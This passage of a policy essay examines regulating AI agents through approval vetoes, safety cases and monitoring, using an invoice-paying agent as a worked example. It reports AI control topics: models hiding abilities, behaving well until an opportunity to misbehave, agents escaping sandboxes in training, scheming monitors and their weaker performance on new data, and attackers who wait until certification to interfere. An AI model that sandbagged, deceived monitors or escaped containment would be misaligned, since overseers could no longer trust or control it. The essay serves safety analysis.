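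Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that a government trying to keep dangerous AI abilities out of people's hands may begin with voluntary tests, move on to licences for new models, and then restrict open weights and what researchers may publish. It is fair to ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop. An approver can partly meet this demand by naming the missing ability in writing, accepting any reasonable way of supplying it, and letting the applicant appeal to someone independent.

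Critics of regulation can have hidden motives too. The Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, which introduces a white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, argues that some policymakers in the United States and Britain portray precaution as hostility to technology to advance a libertarian agenda. Neither side's motives are evidence of whether a particular agent has an adequate log.

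### Moving abroad

Developers might avoid a strict country by moving to a lenient one, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that lower compliance costs could attract AI laboratories and data centres. But European countries, which for many years had weaker standards for drug trials than the United States, later moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider Europe stricter.

A large market helps explain this. A drug company can move its laboratory abroad, but it still needs the FDA's approval to sell to Americans. Rules about deployment are likewise harder to escape by relocating than rules about development. If a British bank must be able to supervise any agent that uses its accounts, a vendor can't avoid that requirement by moving to another country. Deployment rules are much easier to evade when the harm crosses borders, as it would with an open model that helps people break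 into computers anywhere.

A foreign competitor can also make waiting pointless. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of open-weight AI, counts the harm that accumulates before a developer releases its own model. Suppose the monthly harm is 10 and a rival abroad will release an equally risky, unmonitored agent in six months, which everyone will then use for the remaining 54 months. Waiting is then worth 24.3, compared with 27 for releasing the agent immediately and 44.6 for waiting when there is no rival. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about limiting access to advanced models, which they think can gain a few months at most.

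### Resilience instead of refusal

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, by which they mean preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. Hospitals and power companies could use AI to find weaknesses in their own computers, and laboratories that make DNA to order could screen requests for dangerous sequences. These measures work whether an attacker uses a closed model, an open one or no AI at all, whereas refusing a deployment protects nobody once a similar model is available elsewhere.

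They support much of what supervision requires, including reports of serious incidents, early warning systems and better information about how people use AI. They also acknowledge that proprietary models may be easier to monitor. Their disagreement with the rule is about the veto. They call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, citing small drones, which became more popular after the American aviation authority set clear rules in 2016.

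They also expect organisations to be careful without much urging. They think a company will not let an AI system make important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that the project says nobody had tested. Millions of people went back to using Grok soon afterwards. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* puts more weight on biology, which it describes as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

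How far resilience can replace refusal depends mainly on how quickly the harm arrives and whether anyone can undo it. Resilience makes most sense for harm that appears gradually or in many small incidents, because people can learn from the early ones. It is less reassuring if the first serious incident could be an engineered pandemic. A government can still use both approaches, for example by screening DNA orders and refusing to let an unsupervised agent place them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have so far done little to build resilience. An approver deciding about an agent today therefore has to consider the defences that exist, which may be much weaker than the ones Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

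### Does refusal lead to better monitoring?

Supporters of the rule hope that refusals will make companies invest in monitoring. Carpenter and Ezell cite mathematical models that give this some support, in which firms test more when a regulator with higher standards than their own can veto the product. Drug companies also earn most of their profit from new products, so they have a reason to keep a good reputation with the regulator that will decide on the next one. AI companies, which replace their models every few months, might have an even stronger reason.

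These models cover testing before release, and monitoring after release may not respond in the same way. Evidence from the cases is mixed. Natalizumab's maker proposed TOUCH to get the drug back on sale, and OpenAI improved its containment while its training runs were on hold. The bitcoin refusals produced much less, and the SEC did much of the decisive price analysis itself. None of these cases shows what the companies would have done without a refusal.

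A vendor will pay for monitoring only if it expects a good enough chance of approval in return. Suppose approval would earn the vendor $10 million and monitoring would cost $3 million. The vendor should invest if monitoring gives it more than a 30% chance of approval. With published criteria, the chance might be 90%, and the vendor would gain $6 million on average. If nobody will say what monitoring would be enough, the chance might be 20%, and the vendor would lose $1 million on average. It would do better to give up, as Libra's developers did, or to spend the money on lobbying.

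A vendor can add a payment log within weeks, but even a clear reward will not produce a method that nobody knows how to build, such as one for reading a model's aims from its internal activity. A single company may also invest too little in that research, because its competitors would benefit from the results without paying. Public funding would probably help the research more than another refusal.

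Narayanan and Kapoor warn against laws that recognise only two kinds of decision, fully automated ones and ones a person approves. Under such a law, a company with a good way to supervise 2,000 payments without checking each one would face the same burden as a company with no supervision. Google suggests that companies will invest more in safeguards if doing so reduces their regulatory burden. An approver could apply this by raising an agent's payment limit as monitoring of the agent improves, so the company benefits from each improvement before the monitoring is complete.

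### Why drug-style approval fits AI badly

Any approver who refuses AI deployments also needs to know what people are deploying. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that allow drug approval to work, and find that frontier AI does not yet meet many of them:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | Further training or new tools can change a model's risks, and it is unclear when it becomes a new product |
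| Identifiable firms | A known sponsor applies for approval | The leading developers are well known, but many other firms modify and deploy their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Large samples and familiar harms, such as liver damage | No established signs of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Companies must register a drug before testing it on people | Developers share little about their internal tests |
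| Visible development | Insurers and doctors make secret sales difficult | Small laboratories may escape notice, though large training runs need data centres |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, insurers and a manageable number of firms | Professional standards and other institutions are still developing |

They consider enforcement and the lack of good tests the greatest obstacles. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no one watches AI developers nearly as closely. Tests also tend to cover dangers that people have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on mortgage companies but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the harmful events that frontier AI might cause, and proposes that experts systematically invent scenarios and then estimate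 the losses.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, think testing has a deeper problem, which is that no theory links an AI model's answers on a test to its answers to new questions. Physics provides such a link for crash tests, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h will also protect them at 40. They imagine a talking toy that refuses every dangerous request in a test. If all those requests happen to contain the word "help", the toy may have learned to refuse only requests with that word, and will answer a child who asks for bomb instructions without using it.

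This argument is too pessimistic if it is used to reject all testing, since doctors used aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. But it gives approvers a reason to rely less on tests and more on supervision, and Stanovsky and colleagues themselves recommend human oversight for high-risk uses. A parent who reads the toy's conversations can notice a bad answer that no tester thought of, though perhaps only after the child has heard it.

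Supervising a deployment does little about Carpenter and Ezell's other conditions. An approver cannot refuse a model that a small laboratory never reports. Barring a company from selling a model may not remove the danger either, because somebody might steal the model, whereas a rejected drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf. OpenAI's agents escaped while still in training. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for some kinds of development as well as for release.

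Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval of AI is impossible. When the United States began regulating drugs in 1906, it did not require approval before sale, and officials could only inspect medicines and remove them from the market. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, as testing methods improved and scandals changed the law. Governments could similarly start by making AI developers register their models and report incidents, then add a veto once regulators know what to look for. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe harms may be hard to recover from under this approach. Learning from experience is a reasonable way to regulate agents that pay invoices, but it is much riskier for the long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues want to ban.

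## How the principle fits with safety cases

Carpenter and Ezell see the lack of good tests as one of the greatest obstacles to drug-style approval of AI. With a safety case, much of this problem falls to the applicant, who has to produce a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. This replaces a fixed set of tests. The approver can refuse because the argument fails, without having to prove that the system has done harm.

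### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. The defence, aerospace, car and healthcare industries later adopted them. Safety cases are used in regulation that sets a goal and lets the operator decide how to meet it. This approach suits AI because a rule that requires a particular safeguard may be out of date within a year.

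A safety case starts with a claim, for example that an invoice agent will send no more than two large payments a year to the wrong account. The evidence might be a trial in which the agent made few mistakes. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, perhaps because the trial invoices came from the suppliers the agent will be paying. People easily forget the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for going straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

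The applicant should also record any reasons for doubt, such as the fact that nobody tried to defraud the agent during the trial. Safety engineers often draw the whole case as a flow chart, with smaller claims under the larger ones they support. If some evidence turns out to be wrong, readers can see which claims depend on it.

When an approver refuses a deployment because of a gap in its safety case, the reason is usually insufficient evidence. But if the unsupported claim is that staff can stop a bad payment before it leaves the bank, the reason is inadequate supervision.

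### Which arguments depend on monitoring

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make for an AI system's safety into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, is in jail, or doesn't steal. It is also safe if the head of a security firm says it is and deserves to be believed. The paper covers catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths, but the same arguments apply to smaller harms.

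| Argument | What the developer has to show | How far it depends on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not do the harm even without restrictions | Little at first, but people may later find ways to make the system more capable |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the system from doing the harm | Usually a great deal, though a fixed limit can sometimes be enough |
| Trustworthiness | The system could do the harm but will not | Not in principle, but its behaviour in use may differ from its behaviour in tests |
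| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser judges the system safe | As much as the argument for trusting the adviser does |

To argue inability, a developer has a red team work out how somebody could misuse the model and design safe "proxy tasks" that the model should be able to do if it could do the harm. For example, if a model cannot answer basic questions about how to make a biological weapon, nobody has to ask it to build one. The developer also trains the model on human demonstrations of the tasks, in case it is hiding an ability or needs a little help to show it. If the model still fails, it is probably incapable of the harm, even on a computer that nobody monitors.

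That conclusion can stop being true as users find ways to improve the model. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer either to show a wide margin of safety or to track these improvements and be able to withdraw the model.

In a control argument, the developer assumes that some users and some copies of the model will try the most effective way of doing harm, and shows that the safeguards would stop them. Monitoring is often one of those safeguards. A cap on the size of each payment limits the damage without monitoring, but a thief can get around it by making many small payments.

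A trustworthiness argument is harder to support. Testers may never find the rare input that makes the model misbehave, and users may collectively try much harder than testers to get around its safeguards. The model might also behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think ruling this out for advanced systems will probably take fundamental research.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* predicts that developers will rely first on inability, then on control, and later on trustworthiness and deference as models become more capable. OpenAI has already passed the first stage for cyberattacks. Its September 2026 *Path to Astra* states that, with the right tools, the Astra model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could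 hardly argue that such a model was incapable of serious harm, so its case for release had to rest largely on safeguards.

Some researchers hope to base safety cases on a model's written reasoning, as the title of *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) indicates. Such a case gets weaker as models become harder to monitor, even if nothing else about them changes.

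### When a safety case and a blanket rule disagree

A blanket rule against unmonitored systems would forbid some that a good safety case would allow. OpenAI published the weights of its early language model GPT-2, so it cannot monitor or recall the copies. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2 as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A safety case for GPT-2 would pass on the grounds that the model is too weak to cause one, and refusing to deploy it would achieve very little.

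A deployment can also be supervised and still fail its safety case. An invoice agent might have a complete log, a monitor and a stop button, and still lose too much money because the monitor misses a fifth of the serious errors. An approver who only checks that monitoring exists would approve it. The FDA avoided this mistake when it refused tolebrutinib even though the company had offered weekly blood tests.

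Most of the conflict disappears if the rule requires only adequate supervision. Clymer and colleagues illustrate this with a commitment Anthropic made in 2023 about models able to survive and copy themselves on the internet. They summarize the reasoning behind it as the claim that a model is probably safe if it cannot replicate by itself, or if its weights are secure and people monitor its actions well enough. If monitoring is lost, the argument still holds for a model that can't replicate but fails for one that can.

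An approver should find out which argument the safety case rests on before treating a lack of monitoring as decisive. If the applicant relies on control, and control relies on monitoring that doesn't work, the approver should refuse. If the applicant has a convincing inability argument with a wide margin, the approver can accept much less supervision.

Even a convincing argument may be wrong, though, and without monitoring, people might not find out until the harm was obvious. The simple rule is also worth keeping because it is quicker to apply. A safety case can take months to write and assess, but someone can check in an afternoon whether staff can see an agent's payments and stop them. The approver could check this first, and require a full safety case only from applicants who fail the check but still believe their system is safe, or whose system could do serious harm.

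### A safety case for the invoice agent

The company in the earlier examples receives 40,000 invoices a month. If the agent takes 25 actions on each, such as opening the invoice, finding the order and looking up the supplier, it takes a million actions a month. If it makes one serious error (sending more than £10,000 to the wrong account) per 100,000 actions, it makes 10 a month, or 120 a year.

A monitor that catches 99% of them misses roughly one every ten months, while one that catches 80% misses two a month. The company has decided that it can tolerate two misses a year.

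Before making the safety case, the company has to say what the system includes. Manheim and Homewood point out that a factory could treat its human quality inspectors as part of an automated production line or as separate from it, and that the choice affects how managers run the line. Here the system should include the agent, the monitor, the staff who respond to alerts and the bank's settings, because any of them could let a bad payment through.

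The company monitors the agent much as AI companies monitor their own, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. A second AI model flags suspicious activity and staff review it. The bank holds every payment for 24 hours, so that they can still cancel it. The company's safety case looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes no more than one serious error per 100,000 actions | 105 serious errors in a trial of half a million invoices, or 12.5 million actions | Real fraudsters will adapt |
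| The monitor flags at least 99% of serious errors | It flagged all 300 errors that testers planted | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| Staff cancel at least 99.5% of the bad payments it flags within 24 hours | They cancelled all 600 in a series of drills | Few of the drills took place at weekends |
| No payment avoids the hold | The bank has switched off instant transfers on the account | Somebody could switch them back on |

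The evidence supports each of the three figures at 95% confidence, so they are cautious limits rather than best guesses. Together, the monitor and staff stop 0.99 × 0.995, or about 98.5%, of serious errors. That leaves about 1.8 a year, just under the company's limit. If staff cancelled only 99% in time, matching the monitor's 99% reliability, about 2.4 a year would get through and the case would fail.

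The company also has to limit false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000, staff get about 1,000 false alarms a month along with the 10 real errors. At four minutes each, reviewing them takes 67 hours. If it wrongly flags one in 100, reviewing takes about 670 hours, the work of four full-time clerks. Only one alert in 1,000 is then real, and after a few weeks staff would probably start dismissing alerts without reading them. The drills should therefore mix the planted errors with a realistic number of false alarms.

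The parts of the system can also fail together. If the agent and monitor run on the same language model, a forged invoice good enough to fool one may well fool the other. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then make the system look safer than it is. Clymer and colleagues recommend examining each part first and then how the parts interact, and the second step should reveal a problem like this.

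### When the planted errors are too easy

The second claim in the table is the easiest to get wrong. Perhaps 297 of the 300 planted errors were duplicate payments, which the monitor always catches, and only three involved a fraudster changing a supplier's bank details. If the monitor catches 80% of that kind of fraud, it still has about an even chance of catching all three and getting a perfect score.

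In real use, half the serious errors might involve changed bank details. The monitor would then catch 90% of errors overall and miss one a month, six times the company's limit. If fraudsters noticed the weakness and all the errors were of this kind, it would miss two a month. Planting 3,000 errors in the same proportions would measure the catch rate more precisely, but only for a mix of errors that may differ from the mix in real use. The testers should plant a few hundred of each kind and report the results separately.

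Monitors for AI agents tend to perform worse on new material. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* describes monitors that read records of an agent's work to judge whether it was secretly pursuing its own aims. The best one had an AUROC of 99.3% on the data used to develop it and 93.9% on a separate set of programming tasks. AUROC is the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen bad example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so the chance of getting the order wrong rose from 0.7% to 6.1%, almost nine times as high. Half of the examples were bad, so the test is also very different from a job where one action in 100,000 is a serious error.

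Testing on real incidents has a different weakness, which is that it can include only incidents somebody noticed. When OpenAI developed a new monitoring system for models that work on long tasks, it replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is better than relying on invented examples, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards would catch the kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed, which are the most important for a monitor to catch.

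In *All Monitoring Papers*, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, asks for a nearly unlimited supply of test records with reliable labels, ideally from sources it can refresh as agents change. One method is to give an agent a main task and a hidden side task. For example, testers could tell an invoice agent to pay a batch of suppliers and also slip in a payment to a fake one. By checking afterwards whether that payment went through, they would know for certain which records the monitor should flag.

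Apollo also treats monitoring as a contest in which one team improves the monitor while another tries to get past it. Based on these ideas, a developer could also claim in a safety case that the monitor's testers knew the right answers, that skilled people tried to beat the monitor, and that the test used the current version of the agent.

### What a certificate cannot guarantee

Even a perfectly representative test would cover only the period in which it took place. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers an attacker who can interfere with an AI system both during a test and afterwards, for example by controlling a tool it uses. The attacker waits until the system is certified before interfering. Until then, the system behaves exactly like one that nobody is attacking, so no test can distinguish the two. Carmakers did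 something similar with devices that reduced a car's emissions only during official tests.

If nobody inspects the system after it passes, an attacker who waits can cause, on average, at least this many extra failures:

*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − *γ*)

Here *H* is the number of uses that the certificate allows, *v* is the failure rate during an attack, *p* is the normal failure rate, and 1 − *γ* is the minimum chance that a system nobody is attacking will pass. Suppose a certificate lets the invoice agent take 12 million actions, a year's work, and an attacker can raise its serious errors from 1 to 5 per 100,000 actions. If the test passes at least 95% of sound agents, the attacker can cause 12,000,000 × 0.00004 × 0.95, or about 456, extra serious errors.

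This result holds however long the test is. A longer test can measure the agent's present error rate more precisely, although halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many trials. But only continued supervision or a certificate that expires sooner can restrict what happens after the test.

Singh also ran the attack on AI agents doing simulated banking tasks. Attackers who waited for the certificate caused about two additional security violations in every four tasks. When a monitor kept running and could permanently revoke the certificate, violations fell from 12 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, even though the attacker could see how the monitor worked and what it had recorded. Revocation also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed.

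This is a strong reason to care about supervision even when an applicant has excellent test results. An approver can revoke a certificate only if someone can see that the system has started to fail, and revoking it helps only if someone can then stop the system. The result holds only if there is an attacker or a model that deliberately waits. There is no reason to expect ordinary software that passed a representative test to behave worse the next day. But the invoice agent handles money and reads documents from strangers, so its approver should expect somebody to attack it.

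### Deciding in advance when to stop

Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and that regulators revoke approval immediately if new evidence invalidates it. Approval would also last only for a fixed period, as certificates in other industries do. Before the company switches the agent on, when nobody yet depends on it, it could agree on the conditions for stopping the agent.

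One condition for stopping the system could be that two serious errors get past both the monitor and the staff in the same month. If the claims in the safety case are true, this will happen in about 1% of months, so the company will rarely stop the system by mistake. If the monitor catches only 80% of errors, it will happen in about 60% of months, and the company will probably discover the problem within two or three months.

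If the company hears about only half of the missed errors, though, the condition will be met in just 27% of months, and a bad monitor could easily stay in use for half a year. Checking a random sample of completed payments against suppliers' own records would help, because it doesn't depend on suppliers complaining.

Other conditions can stop the agent before any money goes missing. If the monitor stops working, the bank should hold all payments until it is running again. If the vendor replaces the language model, the company should repeat the planted-error test before letting the new one make payments. If the queue of unread alerts grows longer than staff can clear in 24 hours, the hold no longer protects the company, so the agent should stop until they catch up. All three conditions resemble the natalizumab checklist because the agent stops without anyone having to convince others that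 it is dangerous.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

By 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both written safety cases into their safety frameworks, as Feakins and colleagues note, but leading developers still disagreed about when safety required a pause in training. During its first training pause, in August, OpenAI also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the run would wait while the company did smaller ones, tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. Anthropic, however, published a 186-page report that month and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

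On 28 September, eight days after another agent escaped from its sandbox, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines say developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. They call full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and say it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complications.

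*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI's safety cases work. A case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it in real time. After the training team writes the case, another employee looks for weaknesses in it and separately estimates the risk in a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case with the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run.

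These guidelines require OpenAI to have monitors that reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour and to keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do. Training pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. A run that OpenAI could not monitor would therefore fail under the company's own guidelines, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

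The arrangement is better than a single sign-off, especially because one worried reviewer can stop a run. But the people who write, criticise and approve the case all work for OpenAI. The guidelines give auditors and an internal safety committee access to the case, and make senior leaders' performance reviews depend partly on safety. These measures may help, but nothing in the arrangement gives an outsider the power to refuse.

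In November OpenAI brought in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will independently evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The programme has procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Access matters because an assessor who sees only the examples OpenAI selects can check whether a monitor works on those, but not whether they are representative.

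### Neglected methods and the Nimrod crash

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases for AI but think that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. They mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. Engineers in other industries start the safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. A jet engine is safe because of many decisions made during its design, and firing birds at it is only one of the later checks. Testing a finished AI model and finding nothing wrong is a similar late check.

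The complaint is particularly relevant to supervision, because developers can lose the ability to supervise a model long before deployment. Feakins and colleagues give the example of an architecture that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. A developer that first considers monitoring when the model is ready to sell will have already spent the money, and will be under pressure to accept whatever monitoring is still possible. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by requiring a safety case before training starts or continues. Two years earlier, Clymer and colleagues had proposed a framework that focused on deployment, though they said developers could adapt it to training decisions.

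Feakins and colleagues also warn about "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to confirm a decision they have already made. In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger. They had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe anyway.

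As Clymer and colleagues recount, Haddon-Cave wanted to turn safety cases into "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues propose using both, with independent experts writing the risk case and the two sides debating in front of the evaluators, as at the FDA's advisory committees. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Their criticism of the history is fair, but it doesn't show that asking somebody to attack a safety case is a bad idea. OpenAI's dissenting report serves much the same purpose as a risk case, although a colleague of the training team writes it rather than an independent expert.

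Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are worth keeping. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases are bad for people's thinking and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Whether a safety case works that way in practice may depend on whether anyone gains from finding a flaw. The company with the invoice agent could pay outside testers a bonus for every false payment they get past the monitor. Otherwise, after a year without a known loss, its staff may start to assume the agent is safe, as the Nimrod's engineers did with their aircraft.
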